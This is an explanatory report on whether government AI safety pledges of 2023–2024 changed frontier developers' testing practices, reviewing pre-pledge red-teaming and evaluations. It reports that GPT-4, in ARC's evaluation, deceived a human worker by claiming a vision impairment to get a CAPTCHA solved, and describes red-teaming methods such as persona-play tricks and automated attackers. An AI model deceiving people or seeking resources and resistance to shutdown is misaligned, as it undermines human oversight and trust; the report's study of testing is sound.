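# Did government AI safety commitments go beyond what frontier developers already did?

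## How to tell whether a pledge changed what companies do

Government AI safety commitments are legally non-binding promises that companies make to governments about how they will test, secure and describe their AI models. Since 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea have obtained such promises from frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each signed both of the main sets of commitments. Within days of the first signing, commentators objected that the companies had promised little beyond what they already did. Whether they were right depends on what the companies would have done if no government had asked, which nobody can observe directly.

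Many of the promises concern testing. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by staff or outsiders, to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Either counts as external testing when the testers do not work for the developer, whether they are contractors, non-profits or government bodies. Developers report some of the results in a system card, also called a model card, which they publish with a model to describe its capabilities, limits and safety tests. A safety framework is a company's published policy that sets risk thresholds, the tests for them, and what the company will do when a model reaches one. It may include a pause pledge, which is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if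 the company cannot keep its risks below a threshold.

### The pledges, 2023 to 2024

The White House commitments came first. President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the official fact sheet. On 21 July those four companies, with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, accepted eight commitments, including security testing before release. Five days later the four companies from the May meeting launched an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

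The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks. The UK government added more companies to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025. Such frameworks already existed before the summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the earliest to September 2023.

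The third family is agreements on government testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for risk assessment. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the other fourteen signatories of the White House commitments had given the US government comparable access by the end of 2024.

### Why high compliance can mean little

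A company can keep a pledge without changing what it does. Political scientists who study treaties faced this problem in the 1990s when they used compliance to judge whether treaties worked. One group of scholars had found that states mostly comply with their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied that selection had biased the finding, because states choose which treaties to make and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

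They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with less rehearsal time can choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, so counting mistakes is of little use without knowing how hard the music was.

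Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe what states would have done, Downs and colleagues suggest two baselines, the state of affairs on the day of signing and a projection of the trend up to that day, though they call both crude. By either standard, many treaties that states complied with look shallow. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, for instance, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction.

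Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives a purer case of compliance without effect. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set the total quota at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, with the possible exception of the Soviet Union, which falsified its figures, but the treaties had almost no effect on whaling. A law can also have an effect where its limits aren't met. In the late 1980s Los Angeles could exceed the federal ozone limit on 180 days in a year, compared with an estimated total of under sixty for 1999. The city was still out of compliance, but few people would say the Clean Air Act had done nothing there.

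The selection problem is, if anything, worse for the AI pledges. The newsletter The Batch reported in *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* that officials drew up the White House terms in consultation with the technology companies' leaders, so the companies helped choose what they would pledge. A compliance score is the share of pledged items for which an assessor found sufficient evidence, usually in public documents, and it cannot correct for this. For example, all sixteen White House signatories met the item on reporting their models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues remark that the market clearly rewards companies for doing that anyway.

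Treaty theory also gives a reason to suspect, though not to conclude, that the White House and Seoul pledges are shallow, since no signatory faces a penalty for breaking its word. In Downs and colleagues' tariff model, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as an agreement gets deeper. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation sustains a cut of only about 37%. Downs and colleagues concede, however, that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for international cooperation than enforcement has. An AI company could likewise go beyond its old habits because its staff or customers came to want it.

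### Baseline and added effect

The baseline is what a company would have done in the same period without the pledge; its practice before the pledge is only an estimate of this. The added effect is what the company did after the pledge minus that baseline. Codification means writing existing practice into a pledge without asking for more. Depth, as Downs and colleagues measure it, concerns what an agreement requires, whereas added effect concerns what companies do afterwards. That makes added effect closer to Raustiala's "effectiveness", the observable and desired change in behaviour that a rule brings about.

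In a hypothetical comparison, one group of companies signed a pledge and a similar group did not. An assessor checks 50 company-practice pairs in each group, once before the pledge and once after. Each pair is one company and one practice, such as red-teaming before release.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | +20 points |
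| Similar non-signatories | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 50 (32%) | +12 points |
| Rise beyond the comparison group | | | +8 points |

The pledge's estimated added effect is 8 percentage points, or four pairs out of fifty, though a press release would report 80% compliance. Of those 80 points, 60 were there before anyone signed, and 12 match the gain among companies without a pledge over the same period.

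The estimate assumes that without the pledge both groups would have improved by the same amount, which could easily be wrong. Non-signatories adopted 6 of the 40 practices they were missing, or 15%. If signatories would also have adopted 15% of their 20 missing practices without the pledge, they would have gained only 3, and the pledge's estimated effect rises from 8 points to 14. If the non-signatories copied the signatories, part of their 12-point gain is also an effect of the pledge, and subtracting it understates the pledge's effect.

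Even this rough calculation mostly can't be done for the real pledges. Almost every frontier developer signed, so there are hardly any non-signers to compare them with. The companies that signed the White House pledge in September 2023 could serve as a comparison only for the two months between the first signing and their own, and several of them, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are in a rather different business from OpenAI. There is no baseline either, because nobody scored the companies on the same items before they signed. Wang and colleagues scored 480 pairs (sixteen companies, thirty items) once, on evidence up to 31 December 2024. Their automated search covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that began in February 2023, five months before the first signing, could earn the same point as one that began in response to it. They acknowledge this gap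 and recommend that future signatories report what they changed relative to what they would have done without a pledge.

Occasionally, a rule change serves as a natural experiment. Raustiala cites Montana, which replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably. In the first months, the share of drivers above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5%. There was no comparable experiment for AI companies in 2023, so researchers have to use documents to date each practice at each company, then argue about what the companies would have done without the pledges.

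### What the codification claim has to show

Applied to the AI pledges, the claim that governments merely codified existing practice rests on three premises, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. The practice came first.
2. The text of the pledge asks for no more than that practice.
3. The practice would have continued anyway.

Commentators in July 2023 focused on whether companies already did what they had pledged. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's client note, described red-teaming as something many AI companies already did. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, from another law firm, made the same point about testing before release and added that a number of the companies already published some information about their models. The Batch judged everything except the watermarking of AI output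 relatively easy to fulfil, and thought some companies might be able to say that they already complied. These observations are reasonable, but they don't specify which companies already followed each practice, and a practice that was old at OpenAI could have been new at Inflection.

Whether a pledge requires more than companies already do depends partly on how generously one reads it. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, told the news site Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws, but excludes many problems with the models, arguably satisfies the wording. On that reading, a company could sign and change nothing. But the same pledge lists tests for whether a model can copy itself, which Stein-Perlman said Microsoft and Meta did not appear to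 run. In comments that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, collected in the week of the signing, its fellow Tim Fist distinguished between doing something on paper and doing it well enough to reduce the risk. A pledge can codify a practice that companies follow only on paper and still require much more of a company that takes it seriously.

Critics most often take for granted that companies would have continued the practice without a pledge, but this is their least secure premise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that safety spending is a cost that rivals can undercut, so when one developer lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow. This argument is about incentives and has no measurements to support it, but at least one case fits it. Anthropic announced that it had removed the unilateral pause from its own safety framework, a change that *Silent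 Revision* (2026) catalogues. If baselines can fall, a company whose practices stay the same may be doing better than it would have done without a pledge. If the signatories in the invented example had stayed at 30 of 50 while the comparison group fell from 10 to 6, the estimated added effect would again be 8 points, with no visible change at any signatory.

### How a pledge can still matter

A pledge can improve the leading companies' safety practices, for instance by covering a risk that none of them had tested for. Evidence of this would be a test that matches the pledge's wording and first appears in system cards after the signing.

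A pledge can also spread a practice from the leading companies to the rest. The Seoul signatories affirmed that they would implement "current best practices", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That wording suggests that the pledge largely codified what the best companies already did, but it is a real demand on a company that had no such practices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42, both Seoul signatories, among the companies that have published a safety framework, while Mistral AI and Zhipu AI had published none when METR compiled it. An average over all signatories would hide whether a pledge had this effect on companies that lacked such practices.

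Finally, a pledge can stop a company from dropping a practice once it becomes expensive or slows a release. Years of unchanged behaviour are weak evidence of this, because the company may never have had a reason to drop the practice. Stronger evidence comes from cases where a signatory kept testing even though a rival had cut back or a launch date was at stake. A pledge that its signatories can rewrite on their own will not be good at holding them to a practice.

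### Anticipation

Companies sometimes adopt a practice because they expect a pledge or a law, which makes their earlier practice a less reliable baseline for judging the pledge's effect. Studies of treaties can have the same problem. Downs and colleagues treat the fact that most emissions cuts came before ratification as evidence against the effect of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But governments negotiate and sign a treaty before they ratify it, and manufacturers could read the text in the meantime, so the treaty may have caused some of those early cuts.

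Pressure on companies also built up before the White House pledge. The chief executives had their meeting in May 2023, the European Parliament passed its draft of the AI Act in June, and by July the administration was preparing an executive order and promising to pursue legislation. The Batch described these developments as ample incentive for companies to accept voluntary limits while they tried to shape the coming mandates. Suppose the signatories in the invented example had adopted 5 of their 30 earlier practices only because they knew what they would soon have to sign. Their true starting point is then 25 practices, so their rise is 30 points instead of 20, and it exceeds the comparison group's rise by 18 points instead of 8.

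Upcoming laws can also lead to the opposite error, giving a pledge too much credit. A company that expanded its testing in 2024 may have been keeping its word to the White House, or it may have been preparing for EU rules. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) expected those rules to come soon and have effects worldwide.

Older evidence is less likely to reflect companies acting in anticipation of a pledge. A test that a company wrote up in 2022 is unlikely to have been prompted by a meeting held in May 2023. But a young company's habits in 2022 are a doubtful guide to what it would have done two years and several models later, much as Soviet arms production was a doubtful baseline for treaties that outlived the Soviet Union. If a practice first appeared between the May meeting and 21 July 2023, the public record would be the same whether the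 pledge codified the practice or the company adopted it in anticipation of the pledge.

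## What developers tested before July 2023

Four years before the White House pledge, OpenAI was studying, with outside help, how people might misuse its language models. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared the larger versions would help people write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the next two sizes in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), in November.

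During the delay, OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Its staff saw some talk of misusing the model but no actual misuse. OpenAI also partnered with four research institutions, some of which received the model itself under a legal agreement. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output, and the University of Oregon studied its biases. This was external testing, though the partners mostly studied effects on society rather than attacking the model to find its weak points.

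Staged release gives developers time for such work only while they control the model. Students at two universities replicated GPT-2 on their own. Stability AI tried something similar to staged release in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the model's weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

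OpenAI's outside red-teaming began in earnest in February 2022, when it invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws in its image generator, DALL-E 2, before the release. It then opened the system to a limited number of trusted users. By 18 May, they had made more than three million images and the company had improved its text filters, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI reports in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) that it has used outside red-teamers for its frontier releases ever since.

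### Anthropic and DeepMind attack their research models

Anthropic published the largest study of the period, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on the company's models. In each attack, a worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. The worker picked the more harmful of two answers at every turn and, at the end, rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used such choices to train a separate model that scores answers for harmlessness.

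The workers attacked assistants of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), each in four versions. The results below use the harmlessness scores.

| Version | Safety measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | No clear change with size |
| Prompted | Fourteen sample conversations show the model how to be helpful, honest and harmless | No clear change with size, and not much harder to attack than the plain version |
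| Rejection sampling | The model drafts sixteen answers and the system keeps the two least harmful | Hardest to attack overall, but often because it was evasive |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training rewards answers that the scoring model prefers | Harder to attack as size increased |

The encouraging result in the last row depends on the measure. The scoring model that graded the attacks had also supplied the reward in training, so a high grade is partly to be expected. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with model size for any version. Success was also hard to define. When reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, their agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

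Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged a more basic gap, which was that nobody knew whether the workers who asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. The paper suggests asking specialist organisations to do such tests. Anthropic's staff had also attacked the models informally and found one trick, asking the assistant to play a malevolent character, that is absent from the published data.

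DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to do without human attackers. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. A second copy of Gopher, the attacker, wrote questions.
2. The chatbot answered each one.
3. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive language, flagged the bad answers.

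DeepMind first prompted the attacker with only the beginning of a list of questions to ask someone. It produced 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. DeepMind then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew such replies, and the share rose above 40%. Much of that rise came from asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Penalising the attacker for straying from its earlier behaviour kept the questions more varied but made them less effective.

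The method also found problems other than rudeness. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least thirteen consecutive words from its training data. When the attacker asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, sometimes a real person's mobile number or a suicide helpline given out in the wrong context. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier will miss whole kinds of failure, and recommend using the method alongside human testers.

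Both studies show that these companies knew how to red-team before any government asked them to. They are weaker evidence of what the companies did before a launch, since DeepMind tested a research chatbot and Anthropic did not release Claude, its first public assistant, until March 2023. Neither study measured whether a model could give real help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack.

### GPT-4, the best-documented case

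OpenAI tested for those things before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the fullest public account of testing before the pledge. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting what became a group of more than 50 outside experts. They came from fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human–computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) also reports that the experts' work lasted six months.

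The experts tested early versions of the model with few safeguards, and later ones with safeguards still in development. Testing went in rounds. Paul Röttger, who tried to draw out hate speech and advice on self-harm, told the news site Sifted that he reported what he found, OpenAI dealt with it, and he tried again. OpenAI had also used outsiders to test GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Shrivastava (2023) reports in the Forbes article *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI Models* that the company hired Boru Gollo, a Kenyan lawyer, a month before ChatGPT's launch to test the model for stereotypes about Africans and Muslims.

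To assess weapons risks, the testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research without losing accuracy, and OpenAI concluded that the model added to the risk mainly by finding obscure public information and explaining it to non-experts. Longer answers were often vague or wrong, and the testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. But Andrew White, a chemist and one of the testers, told the Financial Times that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. The results may differ because White gave the model plug-ins that fed it scientific papers and other sources. The system card describes a similar exercise with tools, but it started from a harmless leukaemia drug.

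The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. It was better at phishing and wrote realistic emails if the tester supplied background on the target.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether that program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. In one run the model needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep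 out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC judged the versions it tried ineffective at the overall task. But it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never had the released version, which could handle more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and tests of the released version. So OpenAI commissioned a dangerous-capability evaluation before July 2023, but released the model before the question was settled. ARC also evaluated Anthropic's Claude, as METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) notes. METR is the later name of ARC's evaluation team.

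### What OpenAI changed, and what it left

OpenAI used the findings to collect extra training data so that GPT-4 would refuse requests about dangerous chemicals. It also added prompts written by the red-teamers to its refusal training set. During that training, a GPT-4 classifier checked answers against a written rubric, with criteria such as whether an answer was a refusal and whether it contained harmful content. The classifier's judgments counted towards the model's reward. OpenAI also trained classifiers to detect misuse after release.

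OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed company policy on sensitive topics such as self-harm 29% more often. On a public set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was an older and weaker model, so these improvements don't show how much the red-teaming contributed. The published examples, which OpenAI says it cherry-picked, also include a failure. When asked for a disguised antisemitic message, the launch version wrote that it strongly disliked a group of people who follow Judaism.

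The company was frank about other limits:

- Users could still get around the safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat them.
- Most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries and backgrounds in higher education or industry.
- Staff designed and tested the safeguards mostly in English.
- The system card does not cover image input or versions that customers fine-tune.

OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competition among AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect, but OpenAI launched in March.

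Several testers thought the testing had not gone far enough, including Aviv Ovadya in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*. Heather Frase tested whether GPT-4 could help with crime. According to her employer CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, she argued that systems behave differently once people are using them and wanted a public register of incidents. In Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, most of the OpenAI testers interviewed call the process robust and the company serious about safety, though one GPT-4 tester remembers very busy people "trying to do infinite work". Nathan Labenz, another GPT-4 tester, published OpenAI's instructions, which also invited testers to explore ideas for new products. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do …*, reports that two weeks after GPT-4's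 launch, hundreds of industry, policy and academic figures called for a moratorium on more powerful models and for independent oversight.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Inflection

There is much less evidence about the other companies that signed in July 2023. Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems and other safety commitments*, reported for CNN on the day of the signing that most of the seven already did internal red-teaming, but that they had never before all promised to let outsiders test their systems before release. Diamond does not say which companies did internal red-teaming, and "most" could mean only four, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. We therefore can't infer from the report whether Amazon or Inflection did any.

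Six weeks after the signing, Shrivastava interviewed the heads of AI red teams at Microsoft, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies probably didn't build all four teams from nothing in that time, but interviews from September can't show which models the teams had tested by July, or how thoroughly.

In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into posting racist messages. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. In 2023 it launched Bing Chat, which it has since cited as an example of extensive red-teaming. The Decoder, a technology news site, finds this odd, because the chatbot produced abusive replies and Microsoft had to restrict its use soon after launch. Microsoft may have tested carefully and missed the problem again, or found it and launched anyway. Either way, the existence of a red team is weak evidence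 that the product was safe.

Meta's researchers worked on red-teaming before Anthropic's did. In 2021, when the company was still called Facebook, they published about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke three chatbots. DeepMind used these conversations to train its classifier for offensive language. The largest chatbot had 2.7 billion parameters, so the work is limited evidence of how Meta tested its most capable models. In February 2022, Meta also published a proposal for system cards, which OpenAI lists among the inspirations for its own.

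The main evidence for Google is DeepMind's study, which shows that a Google laboratory in early 2022 had a working method for finding harmful replies. The study does not establish whether anyone applied the method to Bard, Google's public chatbot, before its launch.

### What experts wanted companies to do

By May 2023 hardly anyone in the field disputed that companies should do such testing. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* between 26 April and 8 May, around the time the White House hosted the companies' chief executives. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) Of the 92 people they invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what the leading developers should do,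 from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Practice | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Mean rating | Practice at the time, according to Schuett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 98% | 1.9 | Companies already did it extensively |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 98% | 1.9 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were working on it |
| Red-teaming | 98% | 1.8 | Common at the same three companies |
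| Third-party audits of models | 98% | 1.8 | OpenAI had announced plans; no similar statement from the other two |

The last two rows have the same level of support, yet one practice was common and the other was only a plan at one company. A reader who took the 98% as a description of industry practice would badly overestimate how much external scrutiny already existed. Even "common" may be too strong, since Schuett and colleagues cite just one document each for red-teaming at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also looked for public information on risk assessment before training and found none.

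The agreement is probably a little inflated, because the researchers chose the experts partly from people they knew, and they suspect that the abstract wording made the statements easy to agree with. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and on average they supported the 50 practices more strongly than the academics did. This fits the idea that a pledge to test would meet little resistance inside the companies. They agreed less than academics that developers should tell a government before deploying a powerful model, with a mean of 0.5 against 1.5, though with so few respondents the difference was not statistically significant.

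### Practice before the pledge, company by company

In the table below, "documented" means that a publication describes the practice in some detail. "Partial" means that the only evidence is a brief mention, a later report or work on small models. "Not examined" means that the company's own publications from the period have not yet been searched, so the company may have followed the practice.

| Company | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Published results |
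|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Documented (GPT-4) | Documented (DALL-E 2, GPT-4) | Documented, but preliminary (GPT-4) | Documented (GPT-4 system card) |
| Anthropic | Partial (informal attacks by staff) | Documented (crowdworkers, research models) | Partial (ARC's evaluation of Claude) | Documented (study and data from 2022) |
| Google, including DeepMind | Documented (automated, research chatbot) | Not examined | Partial (work under way in 2023) | Documented (study from 2022) |
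| Microsoft | Partial (later claim about Bing Chat) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Meta | Partial (red team reported in September 2023) | Partial (crowdworkers, small chatbots) | Not examined | Partial (data from 2021) |
| Amazon | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Inflection | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

OpenAI is the only developer with a documented entry in every column, and the only one whose evidence comes mainly from a model it was about to sell. Using GPT-4 as the industry's baseline would therefore understate how much the White House pledge added to what other developers were already doing.

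Finding no record of testing, even after a thorough search, is weak evidence that a company did not test. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most organisations that red-team have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings", because the results contain offensive material and may embarrass the company. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's testers usually signed nondisclosure agreements covering details of the flaws they saw. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. Internal tests are especially easy to miss because they involve no outside participants who might later talk to a journalist.

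A company's silence about testing is still some evidence that it did not test extensively, and probably stronger evidence in 2023 than in 2021. By 2023, OpenAI had shown that a company could publish alarming test results and still sell the model, and an expert quoted by Shrivastava expected companies to start advertising their models as the safest. A company that had brought in dozens of outside experts would have had good reason to say so, while one that had run only a few internal tests might not have mentioned them.

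## The White House commitments of 2023 compared with existing practice

The White House and the companies worked out the July 2023 text together. Diamond describes months of back-and-forth that began with the chief executives' visit in May, during which officials also consulted outside experts on AI safety and ethics. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reports that by 9 June the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, was publicly saying the companies were "stepping forward with commitments".

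### Who signed, and which models the text covers

Seven companies signed the White House commitments on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser for AI, called Apple's decision "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products it had presented that June (interview in Tech Brew, *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI*, 2024). By his account, Apple planned its products before signing, so its signature is weak evidence that the pledge changed its plans.

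The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text of the commitments, limits their scope considerably. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A new model would have to surpass GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2, among others, so every model already on the market was exempt. The limit affects five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, security of model weights, reporting of flaws, marking of AI content and public reports.

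The wording leaves open whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means July 2023, the exemption was temporary, because most serious developers would eventually overtake GPT-4. If it means the day of each release, those five commitments would never apply to a company that always trailed the leader.

For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. If a company's best model scores 60 on some test of general ability and the industry's best scores 100, a new model from that company that scores 90 is exempt under the July text but covered under the September text. The September text is looser in other ways. Companies need to test for the named dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their contracts and privacy law can limit both testing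 and information sharing. The September announcement presented these terms as the promises of the eight new companies and did not extend them to the original seven.

### What was old and what was new

The table shows whether the first two premises of the codification claim hold for each commitment in the July text. The evidence comes mostly from documents that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI published, so the judgements are firmer for them than for Amazon, Meta or Inflection.

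| Commitment | Did the practice come first? | Does the text ask for more? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Yes at OpenAI, partly elsewhere | Yes for most: outside experts and named dangers at every major release |
| 2. Information sharing | Partly, through general industry bodies | A little: a forum for frontier safety |
| 3. Security of model weights | Yes at Microsoft, probably at the other large companies | Hardly: each company's own standards are the measure |
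| 4. Reporting of flaws by outsiders | Yes at Microsoft and Google | Not for a company that already pays for such reports |
| 5. Marking AI images and audio | Under development at Microsoft and Google | Yes, but with no deadline |
| 6. Public reports | Yes at OpenAI, in shorter forms elsewhere | Yes for most: test results for every significant release |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Yes at several companies | No |
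| 8. AI for society's problems | Yes at Google, probably at others | No |

### Safety: red-teaming and information sharing

The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for every major release in scope, with help from independent experts in the relevant fields. They were to give significant attention to five subjects:

- whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain
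- whether it helps people find or exploit software vulnerabilities
- how it uses tools, including any ability to control physical systems
- whether it can copy itself
- bias and other societal risks

OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for most of these before launch and had used outside testers for its frontier releases since DALL-E 2, so the commitment came close to codifying what the company already did.

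The commitment to external testing required more of Microsoft. In a document dated 19 July, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it "will continue" to red-team its systems, but it described external testing of its own models only as a future step. If it trained new and highly capable models, independent experts would test them before release, including for dangerous capabilities. For the OpenAI models it sold through its cloud service, it would refer customers to OpenAI's results. Google wrote in *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together* that it already put its models through adversarial testing. The only outside exercise it named was one at the DEF CON hacker convention the following month. An NPR report published by Michigan Public, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), said that the White House had encouraged companies to take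 part in that event. The report found no clear outline of who else would test the models or how those testers would be chosen.

The White House commitments also give little detail on what a test must include. WilmerHale noted that they set no common tests or benchmarks. Ee and O'Brien, writing for the research organisation GovAI, found nothing on how results should affect the decision to release a model, or on whether senior staff must see them first. The commitments also don't establish whether the outside experts will get the version that is released. ARC never had the released version of GPT-4, and OpenAI could have repeated that arrangement without breaking its commitments. A company could even find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway. The Seoul commitments addressed this gap ten months later by calling for safety frameworks.

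The firm obligation on information sharing is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" that develops shared standards for frontier AI safety. Most of the rest is permissive: the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, and companies will work with governments "as appropriate". Companies already had places to meet, such as the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, both of which Google mentioned in its statement. The text's example of a shared standard, a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, had come out in January, and Microsoft had helped to develop it. The government had also already briefed leading AI companies on cybersecurity threats. The industry lacked a body specifically for frontier models. Ee and O'Brien also saw an indirect benefit in White House backing, which might calm fears that competition law prevents rivals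 from cooperating on safety.

### Security: model weights and outside reports of flaws

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who need it, store the weights securely and run a programme to detect insider threats. Because that programme has to be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property", each company's own practice sets the standard, and a company that guarded its other secrets badly could do the same with its weights.

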